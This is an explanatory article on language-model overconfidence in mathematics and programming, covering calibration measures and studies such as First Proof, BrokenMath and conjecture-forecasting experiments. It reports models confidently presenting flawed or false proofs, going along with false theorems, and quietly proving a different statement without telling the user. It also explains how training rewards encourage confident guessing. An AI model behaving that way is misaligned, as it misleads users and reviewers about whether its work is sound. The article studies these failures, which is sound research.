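# Overconfident language models and the acceptance of their wrong answers in mathematics and programming

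## What overconfidence and wrongful acceptance are, and how they are measured

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People use language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to solve mathematical problems and write software. The answers are often right, but wrong answers tend to be written just as confidently as right ones. *Overconfidence* means that a model assigns more confidence to its answers than their accuracy warrants. *Wrongful acceptance* occurs when the person or program checking a wrong answer judges it to be correct. Either can occur without the other, and researchers measure them with different quantities.

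A mathematical test from February 2026 offers an example of a fluent wrong answer. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof*, published ten questions from their own research whose answers had never appeared on the internet. The second question was whether a single function works for a whole family of cases. Paul Nelson, who had set it, read ChatGPT 5.2 Pro's attempts and found that some built a different function for each case, which answers a much easier question with a well-known solution. The best attempt followed the same route as the human proof up to the decisive step, which was to show that a certain integral is not zero. There it relied on a "standard Howe-vector existence result", a phrase that a reader outside the specialism would have no reason to question, but the condition that this result supposedly guarantees never holds.

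OpenAI tried the same questions with a different, unreleased model. It reported in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it had initially believed the model's proof for question 2 was likely correct, but changed its mind after the mathematicians released their commentary and others analysed the attempt. The organisers did not grade that round (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026), so the verdict on this proof is OpenAI's own. According to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, the organisers' own trials produced confident proofs for all ten questions, but correct proofs for only two.

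### What the model computes, what it writes and what the reader believes

"Confidence" can refer to three things, which may differ. *Internal confidence* is how strongly the model's computation favours an answer. Researchers estimate it from the probabilities the model assigns to the words of the answer, or from how often the model gives the same answer when they run it many times. *Expressed confidence* is how certain the answer sounds, whether through a percentage (if the user has asked for one), a phrase such as "I am not sure", or just an unhedged tone. The *reader's confidence* is how likely a person thinks the answer is to be right after reading it.

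Neither Gemini 3.0 Deep Think nor ChatGPT 5.2 Pro solved Question 6 of the same set, but the wording of their answers differed. Daniel Spielman, who set the question, found that Gemini's output contained a claim to have a proof, some correct statements and then only a very vague account of how to finish. ChatGPT's output contained an admission that it could not answer, followed by a weaker but correct result. Only Gemini's text would mislead a trusting reader. Researchers call it *abstention* when a model declines to answer or states that it does not know.

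UC Irvine (2025) describes experiments by a team led by the cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers. The team defined the *calibration gap* as the difference between a model's knowledge and people's estimate of it, and the *discrimination gap* as the difference between how well the model and people can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. When the team reworded answers to match the model's internal confidence, readers were better at judging them, which suggests that the model contains useful information that its default wording does not convey. Most published figures measure expressed confidence, because anyone can ask a system for a percentage, while outsiders often cannot access its internal probabilities.

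### Measures of the model's confidence

*Calibration* is the agreement between stated confidence and how often the answers given at that confidence are right. A well-calibrated model that puts 80% on each of a large set of answers is right on 80% of them. To turn this into a measurement, suppose that a model gives *N* answers. Let $p_i$ be the stated confidence in answer *i*, as a number between 0 and 1, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Overconfidence is then the mean confidence minus the share of right answers:

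$$\text{overconfidence} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_i y_i$$

A negative value means underconfidence. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) adopted this measure from psychology in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. They found that eleven models from 2024 and 2025 averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy, an overconfidence of nine points.

A single average can hide a good deal. Imagine a model that states 90% on fifty answers and 50% on another fifty, and is right on 70% of each group. Its mean confidence and its accuracy both come to 70%, so its overconfidence is zero, although it is 20 points too sure in one group and 20 points too unsure in the other. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) prevents the cancellation. It sorts the answers into bands by confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy within each band, ignores the sign, and averages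 the gaps in proportion to the number of answers in each band:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{confidence}_b - \text{accuracy}_b\,\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in band *b*. The imaginary model has an ECE of 0.20. ECE depends partly on where the researcher draws the bands, so figures from different papers are only roughly comparable. Michael and colleagues used ten equal bands and an eleventh for answers given with complete certainty. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) used five bands starting at 50%, and the highest contained one problem.

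The *Brier score* needs no bands. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. A model that stated 50% confidence every time would score 0.25 regardless of how many answers were right, so 0.25 is a useful baseline for uninformative confidence.

None of these measures directly tests whether the model is *more* confident when it is right than when it is wrong. That property is *discrimination*, and the usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Despite its name, it has a simple meaning. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random; AUROC is the chance that the right one carries the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half:

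$$\text{AUROC} = P(p_{\text{right}} > p_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(p_{\text{right}} = p_{\text{wrong}})$$

A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

If a model gives ten answers, each with a stated confidence of 90%, and six are right, its mean confidence exceeds its accuracy by 30 percentage points. All ten answers fall in one confidence band, so the ECE is also 0.30. Each right answer adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the Brier sum and each wrong one adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The sum is 0.06 + 3.24 = 3.30, so the Brier score is 0.33. The AUROC is 0.5 because every answer has the same confidence, which therefore can't be used to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The table compares this example with two variations on the same ten answers, using bands ten percentage points wide.

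| Stated confidence | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all ten | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 60% on all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 94% on the six right, 84% on the four wrong | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 1.0 |

The model in the second row is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. The model in the third row is far too confident and has the worst ECE of the three, but a user who checked its four least confident answers would find every error. Real systems can resemble the third row. When Khaitan and colleagues asked a frontier model to forecast which open conjectures it could solve, its forecasts averaged 62% and its success rate was 10%, but the forecasts had an AUROC of 0.71.

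The distinction also applies to general warnings, which may be accurate about a collection of results but leave a reader unable to tell which ones are wrong. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the company warned at the release that some unverified results could contain errors. A day later, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), it withdrew three of them because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction on which the other two depended.

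### Measures of acceptance

On the reader's side two quantities are easy to confuse, because both count wrong answers that someone accepted. The *false acceptance rate* (many papers call it the false positive rate) divides them by all the wrong answers. *False trust*, in the definition of Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, divides them by all the accepted answers:

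$$\text{false acceptance rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers accepted}}{\text{all wrong answers}}$$

$$\text{false trust} = \frac{\text{wrong answers accepted}}{\text{all answers accepted}}$$

The false acceptance rate measures how well a reviewer detects errors. For someone who relies on the reviewer's approval, the relevant measure is false trust, which depends on both the model and the reviewer.

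Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 70 of them right, and a reviewer accepts 90% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. The reviewer then accepts 63 right answers and 18 wrong ones. The false acceptance rate is 60%, while false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, is 22% (18 of 81). If the model gets 95 answers right, the same reviewer accepts, on average, 85.5 right answers and 3 wrong ones, so false trust falls to 3.4% (3 of 88.5) even though the reviewer is no better at spotting mistakes. If the model gets only 50 right, false trust rises to 40% (30 of 75).

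Palod and colleagues used this last mixture in their experiment, giving each participant four right answers and four wrong ones to judge. This was a sound choice, because people who trust everything look like good judges when a model is nearly always right. At 95% accuracy, a set of eight answers would contain on average 0.4 wrong ones, too few to show much about anyone's judgement. Such experiments therefore measure detection well, but their false trust figures (between 41% and 47% in this study) overstate how often accepted answers are wrong in ordinary use, where most answers are right. Estimating the rate in ordinary use from these figures also requires assuming that reviewers behave the same way in both settings. People who rarely meet an error may well check less carefully, and then false trust would fall by less than the arithmetic implies.

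The model's accuracy depends in turn on the questions, and seventy per cent is still a realistic figure for hard ones. In the third round of First Proof, in October 2026, referees counted seven of ten solutions by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as correct, according to the scores in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026).

*Over-reliance* means following a model's output when one's own judgement or a check would have done better, and it differs from both measures. Someone who accepts a wrong proof that nobody could have checked in the time available has made a false acceptance, but has not necessarily relied on the model too much.

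### How developers train the models

Training begins with *pre-training*, in which developers run a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, over an enormous collection of text that includes web pages, books, scientific papers and program code. At each point the network computes a probability for every possible next *token* (a word or a piece of a word), and an optimisation procedure adjusts the numbers to make the actual next token more probable. Formally, the procedure minimises the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the actual next token. This formula doesn't measure truth, though truth has some indirect influence because good texts contain many correct statements. The network also learns the style of proofs and programs. In a mathematical paper, for example, an appeal to a standard result is probable whether or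 not the result exists.

Pre-training produces a system that continues text, and developers train it further to make it answer requests. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs and mark the one they prefer. Asking people about every output would cost too much, so developers train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict these preferences. It gives each output a score *r*, and the predicted probability that people prefer output A to output B is usually $1/(1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)})$. The developers then adjust the language model so that its outputs earn higher scores, generally with a penalty for changing too much from the original model. The language model is thus trained for predicted approval, and if people comparing two proofs cannot tell the sound one from one that only looks sound, their choices give the reward model no information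 about which is sound.

For some tasks, a program can compute a *verifiable reward* without human judgment, for example 1 if the final answer matches the known one or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. Abouzaid and colleagues say that FrontierMath, a set of difficult problems whose answers are integers or symbolic expressions, suits both automatic grading and this kind of training, but that proofs still need human graders. Checking only the final answer can also miss faulty reasoning, since a wrong argument can end in a right answer. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) examined 32 questions on which a baseline model had reached the right answer only by faulty reasoning. On these, the rate of right answers with faulty reasoning ranged from 4 in 29 for GPT-5-thinking to 12 in 25 for o4-mini. In each such case, a reward for the final answer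 would have reinforced a bad argument, though the rates are a poor guide to mathematics in general because of how the questions were selected.

### Why mathematics and programming

Mathematics and programming are good fields for studying confidence and acceptance because their answers are often definitely right or wrong. A proof either establishes its statement or has a gap, and two competent readers who disagree can usually find the line they disagree about. A *unit test* is a small program that runs code on a chosen input and checks whether the result matches the expected one. In mathematics, a program can check every step of a *formal proof*, which is written in a language such as Lean.

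Checking a result can nevertheless take far longer than producing it. OpenAI estimated that an average result in its October release took computing equivalent to about three hours of work with ChatGPT Pro, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Scientific American reports that a typical mathematical proof takes half a year or more to pass peer review, and that the organisers of First Proof tried to speed this up for the second round by paying experts to spend two days grading together. The style of the output also makes checking harder. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes mathematicians' complaints that the laboratories' papers are almost impenetrable to human readers.

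The organisers of First Proof accounted for this in the scoring of their third round. A wrong solution could receive a negative score, while a blank or an acknowledged partial result received zero for correctness (*From Solvers to Research*, 2026). One system in that round, Siege, which runs on Claude Opus 5.5, submitted nothing on five of the ten problems.

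## How confident models are when they are wrong

A scoring rule that penalises wrong solutions but not blanks helps only a system that can identify which of its solutions are likely to be wrong. This requires a measure of the system's confidence in each solution. Researchers can measure this confidence in several ways, which often give different results for the same answer.

### Obtaining a confidence from a model

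The most direct way to measure a model's confidence is to use its token probabilities. The answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter, so a researcher can look up the probabilities the model assigns to A, B, C and D and treat the highest as its confidence. This method fails for longer answers. The probability of one answer is split among equivalent forms such as "1/2", "0.5" and "one half", and the probability of a whole proof is a product of thousands of token probabilities, so it is tiny whether the proof is right or wrong.

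Michael and colleagues had planned to compare token probabilities with stated percentages, but noticed a problem when models reason in writing before answering. Once a model has written that the answer should be C, the letter C is almost certain to follow, so the token probability mostly measures whether the model copies its own conclusion.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, avoided the problem of length by showing the model a question with a proposed answer and asking whether the answer was correct. They measured the model's confidence in an answer of any length as the probability it gave to the single token "True", which they called P(True).

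Asking for a percentage is easier and works with any chatbot, but the model generates that percentage as text, and it follows the habits of human writing. In the tests by Michael and colleagues, multiples of five made up 91% of the confidences stated by ordinary chat models and 61% of those stated by *reasoning models*, which developers train to write out long working before they answer. Fewer than 1% of the token probabilities were multiples of five.

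A researcher can also ask the same question many times and count how often the most common answer appears. If eight runs out of ten give 12, the confidence in 12 is 80%. This catches answers that the model reaches by luck, but a model that makes the same mistake every time will look certain. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, repeated a set of yes-or-no reasoning questions five times with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and fewer than 2% of the answers changed in each repetition. GPT-4o got only about two thirds of such questions right, so by this measure it would have looked nearly certain of its answers even though about a third were wrong. Agreement between runs also depends on how much randomness the researcher allows in the output, and it is hard to count for proofs, because two correct proofs of the same theorem may have no line in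 common.

### Calibration before and after post-training

Kadavath and colleagues found that large pre-trained models were generally well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 later found that the model was well calibrated before *post-training* (RLHF and the other training that follows pre-training) but clearly less so afterward.

The pattern has persisted in newer models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six models whose developers had published versions from before and after post-training. It used multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects and measured confidence by the token probabilities of the four answer letters. On average, post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and ECE by 0.13. Adding the chat format, the markup that separates the user's messages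 from the assistant's, raised ECE by another 0.03. The increase varied a good deal between models, with ECE rising from 0.06 to 0.11 in Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.06 to 0.42 in Gemma 3 4B. The reasons lie in what the training rewards, which the next section covers.

The same researchers then asked models directly for their confidence in an answer, and found that they stated more confidence when the answer appeared to be their own. The stated percentage was 18 points higher on average when the same answer was placed in the assistant's part of the conversation instead of the user's. The difference ranged from under 2 points for the larger Llama to 35 for the larger Qwen3. A user can make use of this by pasting a model's answer into a new message as their own and asking how likely it is to be right. However, the researchers put each of the four options in the assistant's part in turn, so the model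 usually had not chosen the answer it rated. The effect may be larger or smaller when the answer follows the model's own long argument.

This design also helps explain why the small Qwen3 model's ECE was 0.24 by token probability but 0.65 by stated percentage. The probabilities of four letters can add up to at most 1, but a model asked about four options one at a time can give each of them 90%. Only one option in four is right, so the ECE would then be 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65. When Michael and colleagues compared the two methods on the models' chosen answers alone, stated percentages were usually slightly better calibrated than token probabilities.

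### Forecasts for a hundred open conjectures

Unlike multiple-choice questions, research problems in mathematics have no answer key. Khaitan and colleagues tested a frontier model on such problems by asking it to predict its own success. On 12 August 2026, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra compiled a list of 100 conjectures in geometric analysis, the field that studies curved shapes using differential equations. The researchers asked for half to be obscure and half moderately well known. They also asked for problems that the model gave at least a 50% chance of resolving in one or two focused sessions, with a probability for each. The same model worked on all of them until 1 September, using literature searches, computation and parallel copies of itself, some of which acted as reviewers.

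The analysis excludes thirteen problems. Eight already had solutions when the model made its forecasts. The model had solved two of these itself while compiling the list, and the other six had solutions in the literature, although the list wrongly gave five of them as open. The remaining five problems had defective statements. For two of these, the model had found an answer that was correct for the problem as written but not as intended. One statement, for example, allowed a parameter to be zero, which made the central equation hold automatically. The researchers counted neither answer as a success.

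The model solved nine of the 87 remaining problems, and all nine solutions have machine-checked proofs. The mean forecast was 0.617, which corresponds to about 54 solutions. The success rate was 0.103 (95% confidence interval 0.055 to 0.185).

| Forecast | Problems | Mean forecast | Solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 | 5.3% |
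| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 | 0% |

The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% for every problem. Forecasting 10% for every problem would have scored about 0.09. The ECE was 0.513, which equals the difference between the mean forecast and the success rate because the forecasts were too high in every band. The excess was between 45 and 57 points in each of the four bands with more than one problem, so subtracting 50 points from each forecast on this list would have given a reasonable estimate.

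The model's ranking of the problems seems to have been somewhat informative, with an AUROC of 0.714. It solved four of the 17 problems with forecasts of 75% or more (24%) and five of the other 70 (7%). But nine successes are few, and they were not independent. One compactness argument settled two of them, and one normal-form analysis settled another three. When Khaitan and colleagues allowed for this by resampling groups of related problems, the 95% interval for the AUROC ran from 0.41 to 0.91, which includes chance (0.5). The model solved only one of the better-known conjectures, and it had given that one the lowest forecast the rules permitted. The paper also does not report how much effort went into each problem. If the model worked longer on the problems it had rated highly, the forecasts were partly self-fulfilling.

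The overconfidence is much better established than the ranking, though the study's design probably exaggerated it. If a model's estimates are noisy, the problems it rates above 50% will include more overestimates than underestimates, even if the errors cancel out over all problems. The model also had to list 100 conjectures. If it knew of only 30 promising ones, it could complete the list only by inflating its forecasts for the rest, and nearly half of the valid problems did receive forecasts below 60%. Because the list included no forecasts below 50%, the study does not show whether the model can recognise hopeless problems. It also tested only one model. Still, the need to fill the list does not easily explain a success rate of 37.5% on problems where the forecasts averaged 82.5%.

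Khaitan and colleagues report that high forecasts repeatedly went wrong when the model mistook a plausible reduction for a proof. The only problem to receive a 90% forecast concerned the index of a particular minimal hypersurface, and the model reduced it to a family of inequalities that it could not prove. Another problem, with an 85% forecast, was reduced to finding the signs of two explicit quantities and remained open.

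The final record lists only partial progress on 75 of the 87 problems, and other people's work closed three more, so these failures were not wrong answers that a reader might accept. The model was far too confident before it began, but a separate copy checked each claimed solution, and after the attempt the model left the unsolved problems marked as open. The paper doesn't report how many false proofs that check rejected, which would be more useful to anyone working with a single unchecked answer.

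### Why harder questions bring more overconfidence

The gap of 51 points on open conjectures is far larger than the nine points Michael and colleagues found across eleven models, and much of the difference probably comes from the difficulty of the questions. Their question sets ranged from science trivia to logic puzzles from the American law school admission test. Most models were underconfident on the easy sets. OpenAI's o3, for instance, answered 98% of the trivia questions correctly but stated 83% confidence. GPT-4o was overconfident on the logic puzzles, stating 86% confidence when it was right on 36%.

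One test uses American life tables to vary difficulty while keeping everything else the same. The model is given a person's sex and current age, predicts their age at death, and gives the probability that the prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The true probability comes from the tables. For a margin of one year, models gave a probability of 34% on average when the true figure was 10%. For a margin of 20 years, they gave 81% when it was 92%.

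Psychologists have long observed this *hard-easy effect* in people. It appears whenever confidence falls less than accuracy as questions get harder, so it doesn't require a special bias towards hard questions. If a model's accuracy falls from 95% on an easy test to 35% on a hard one while its confidence falls only from 90% to 70%, the model is 5 points underconfident on the easy test and 35 points overconfident on the hard one. A model's overconfidence therefore depends partly on how hard the test is, and low overconfidence on school-level questions is weak evidence of low overconfidence on research problems.

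Sun and colleagues found an extreme case of overconfidence when they tested five models from before 2025 on reasoning questions they had generated, which were unlikely to have been in the models' training data. The models had similar confidence but widely different accuracy, so their overconfidence ranged from 20 percentage points for o1 to 60 for GPT-3.5. People recruited online answered 66% of a sample of the questions correctly, with a mean confidence of 70%.

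When GPT-4o or o1 lowered its confidence by 10 points, its accuracy fell by about 25 points, compared with only about 5 for people. People who gave themselves a 50% chance of being right were correct slightly more than half the time. A stated confidence of 85% was therefore a much stronger warning of error from one of these models than from a person. The relation between confidence and accuracy varies by task, so a user who wants to convert a model's percentages into realistic probabilities has to check them on similar problems. In the conjecture study, for example, the success rate rose by 33 points between forecasts averaging 52.5% and forecasts averaging 82.5%, or about one point for each point of confidence.

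### Whether reasoning improves calibration

In the life-expectancy test, reasoning models judged their own chances of being right much better than the other models did. The correlation between stated confidence and the true probability averaged 0.94 for the five reasoning models and 0.48 for the six others, and mean ECE was 0.04 and 0.15 respectively. Some of this advantage may come from remembering the actual life tables. Michael and colleagues used another model to check whether answers drew on them, and it found strong evidence of this in about 70% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of those from o3, but almost none in the answers from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. On answers without any such evidence, these two still had ECEs of 0.04 and 0.07, while the chat models ranged from 0.08 to 0.27. The advantage therefore seems real, although there are few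 clean cases.

On the logic puzzles, which are closer to mathematics, the models with little overconfidence were the ones that could solve the puzzles, and reasoning models as a class did not have the advantage. The two Claude models were right on 42% and 45% of the puzzles but stated 81% and 71% confidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the study counted as a chat model, was right on 97% and stated 97% confidence.

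In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models to estimate 400 population statistics, such as the share of Germans who score very high on conscientiousness, and to give each estimate a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The ranges contained it 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model. In the nine models with adjustable reasoning effort, more effort widened the ranges but did not significantly improve how often they contained the true value. GPT-5.2 made smaller errors at medium effort than at low, while Claude Opus 4.5 hardly changed. Model size mattered more. The ranges from Claude Opus 4.5 contained the true value 43% of the time, and those from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did so less than 10% of the time.

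Missing answers complicate the comparison. On 89% of the questions, DeepSeek's reasoning model at low effort used up its allowance before answering, and those it did answer tended to be easier. Hobor and colleagues also cite a stronger result by Lacombe and colleagues, who found that larger reasoning budgets made calibration worse because accuracy fell sharply while confidence stayed high.

These findings conflict less than they appear to. Michael and colleagues compared different models, whereas Hobor and colleagues compared different settings of the same model. Thinking also helps more with some of the questions than with others. Someone who knows the life tables can work out the chance of a guess falling within five years, but no amount of thinking reveals how conscientious Germans are. Longer reasoning should help most where it can be used to check the answer. That should include mathematics,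 but neither study asked for a proof. The main studies also use the word "confidence" to mean different things.

| Study | What the confidence refers to | Questions | Stated or forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khaitan and colleagues | Whether the model will solve a problem it has yet to attempt | Open conjectures | 62% | 10% |
| Michael and colleagues | Whether an answer is right | Mainly trivia, reading and logic | 88% | 79% |
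| Sun and colleagues | Whether an answer just given is right | Yes-or-no reasoning | 20 to 60 points above accuracy | About 66% for GPT-4o |
| Hobor and colleagues | Whether a range contains the true number | Population statistics | 95% | 9–44% |

All four results show overconfidence, but the amounts can't be compared directly. A forecast made before the model starts work includes doubt about whether a method exists at all, while confidence in a finished answer concerns only whether it contains a mistake. Giving a range is harder than giving a single percentage because the model has to judge how far off it could be.

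Hobor and colleagues corrected most of the error afterwards with *conformal prediction*. They set aside 30% of the answers, measured how far each estimate had missed the truth relative to the width of its range, and stretched the remaining ranges by the factor that would have covered 95% of those misses. Coverage rose close to 95% in most cases. The method requires a supply of similar questions with known answers. A programmer may have this in years of test records, but it isn't available to a mathematician working on one open conjecture.

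### Proofs of false statements

In all of these tests the researcher asks the model about its confidence. People seldom do this in ordinary use, where a model expresses confidence by presenting a proof. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) measured this kind of confidence by asking models to prove false theorems. The researchers used GPT-5-mini to turn problems from 2025 competitions into plausible but false statements, and a former International Mathematical Olympiad medallist refined the results and discarded the poor ones. For example, one problem originally asked for all functions that satisfy a certain equation, and the altered version asked for a proof that a nonzero solution exists, when there is none. The final set has 504 such statements.

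A model failed if it produced a supposed proof of the false statement. It passed if it pointed out the error or proved the original theorem instead. GPT-5-mini classified each response using three votes, and its labels matched human labels on 95% of a sample of 250. GPT-5 did best, failing on 29% of the false statements, compared with 37.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

Petrov and colleagues call this behaviour *sycophancy*, the tendency to go along with what the user has said. It overlaps with overconfidence without being the same thing, since a model might give way on a statement that it could have refuted. The results suggest that both are involved. On the problems that required proofs, GPT-5 failed on 48% of the altered versions when it could not solve the original, and on 22% when it could. Inability clearly contributes, but the 22% needs some other explanation. An instruction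 to check the statement first cut DeepSeek-V3.1's failures by 34 points, so that model had evidently been passing over errors that it was able to find. Most of the gain came from responses that quietly proved the correct theorem without telling the user that the request was wrong. (A small grading model decided which originals counted as solved, so the split is approximate.)

Failures rose by up to 16 points when the researchers edited the conversation so that the false theorem appeared to be the model's own suggestion. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues similarly found that models assign higher confidence to answers in the assistant's part of the conversation. The effect matters for systems that propose conjectures and then try to prove them.

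Stated confidence was almost useless for picking out the bad proofs. Petrov and colleagues drew 16 responses to each statement from two Qwen3 models and kept either the most or the least confident one. Keeping the least confident response produced the only noticeable gain, 6 points for the larger model. A user who asked for several attempts and trusted the most confident one would therefore have gained nothing. A model that detects a flaw in the statement may well report less certainty.

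Models have since become far better at competition mathematics. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), from the same research groups, reports that GPT-5.5 reached 98% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad and 74% on research-level questions with definite answers. The platform it describes now includes 87 false statements based on research papers from early 2026, and models still "frequently claim to prove false statements" on it. The Decoder's *New math benchmark reveals AI models confidently solve problems* reports similar behaviour on SOOHAK, a problem set in which some problems have no solution. The best score on its hardest solvable questions was 30%, by Gemini 3 Pro. As models improve, the false statements they miss seem to come from harder mathematics, which is broadly what the hard-easy effect would suggest.

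### Confidence in generated code

Programming allows the same test on a larger scale, because a computer can run the answers. In *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024) examined how well a model's confidence predicts whether its code is correct when it writes a function, completes a line or repairs a bug. They judged correctness by running tests or comparing the output with the code a programmer had written. The models, which are now old, were generally poorly calibrated without adjustment.

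*Platt scaling* improved calibration. It fits an S-shaped curve from raw confidence to observed success on past examples, then applies that curve to new ones. A software team could do the same with its own records if its new work resembles the old. But the curve keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so the AUROC doesn't change and it is no easier to tell which functions to check. The fit also depends on the quality of the tests, because a faulty function that passes them counts as a success.

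## How scoring and training rewards encourage confident guessing

Post-training usually makes a model more accurate but worse calibrated. One explanation is that developers score models as many schools score exams. A right answer earns a point, and a wrong answer scores no lower than a blank. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) works out the consequences of this rule. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI.

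### Why guessing pays

If a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", an answer with probability *p* of being right scores *p* points on average, and abstaining scores 0. A model therefore does better on average by guessing whenever its guess has any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. A random date is useless to the person asking, but it has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so it still scores better on average than abstaining.

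Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine mark answers as either right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The nine include MATH and Omni-MATH, which are sets of mathematical problems, and SWE-bench, in which a model changes an existing program and succeeds if the result passes unit tests. A developer who picks the version of a model with the best scores on such benchmarks will tend to pick one that guesses.

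The scoring rule explains why guesses survive post-training, but the errors begin in pre-training. Pre-training tends to produce calibrated models, because if a model gave too much probability to a whole class of statements, scaling that probability down would reduce its average loss. A calibrated model that has not learned someone's birthday has to spread its probability over many dates, nearly all of them wrong. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that the pre-trained model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

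Many mathematical errors are different because the model could in principle work out the answer. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and correctly found one. Longer reasoning can prevent such errors, but the incentive to guess remains whenever the reasoning fails.

Kalai and colleagues show that the usual scoring rule rewards confident guessing. They did not compare the same model trained under two scoring rules, so their paper doesn't show how much overconfidence the usual rule causes.

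### A penalty for wrong answers

Their proposed remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. The test-setter chooses a confidence threshold *t* and makes a wrong answer cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A right answer still earns 1 and an abstention 0, so the average score from answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper gives 2 for this case, which is a misprint.) An answer with an 80% chance of being right then scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, so it is worth giving. An answer with a 60% chance scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so abstaining is better.

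A penalty for wrong answers can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose one model answers all 100 questions on a test and gets 70 right, while another answers only the 60 it is most confident about and gets 57 right. Under the usual rule of one point per correct answer, the first model wins by 70 points to 57. If each wrong answer also loses 3 points, the first model scores 70 − 90 = −20 and the second scores 57 − 9 = 48.

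Some human exams have penalized wrong answers, including earlier versions of the American SAT, and the third round of First Proof gave negative scores to some wrong solutions. Choosing the confidence threshold is difficult. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would depend on the harm a wrong answer does, which varies with the question and the user. They argue that even an arbitrary threshold is fair if the instructions state it, because a single model can then adapt to each test's threshold. If the threshold is hidden, a model that often declines to answer does best on some tests, and one that guesses more does best on others.

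### The same rule in training

Training with verifiable rewards commonly scores answers the same way as the benchmarks. Code that fails its tests, for example, gets the same reward as a message that the model could not solve the problem.

A common training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several attempts at each problem, then makes those that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. Suppose that a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, and that eight attempts at a hard problem consist of one lucky guess, five wrong answers and two abstentions. The average score is 1/8. The lucky guess is 7/8 above average and each of the other seven attempts is 1/8 below, so the training discourages abstentions as much as wrong answers. If all eight attempts score 0, none differs from the average, so problems that the model can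 never solve don't teach it to abstain.

Two papers measured how training with a reward for correctness alone changes a model's stated confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on mathematical problems and separately on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers require combining several documents. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien et al., 2026) trained two Cohere models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, on problems with numerical answers. The table gives results before and after this training on new questions of the same kind.

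| Model and questions | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, HotpotQA | 40% → 63% | 0.53 → 0.37 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
| Qwen 7B, mathematics | 56% → 73% | 0.39 → 0.26 | 0.56 → 0.47 |
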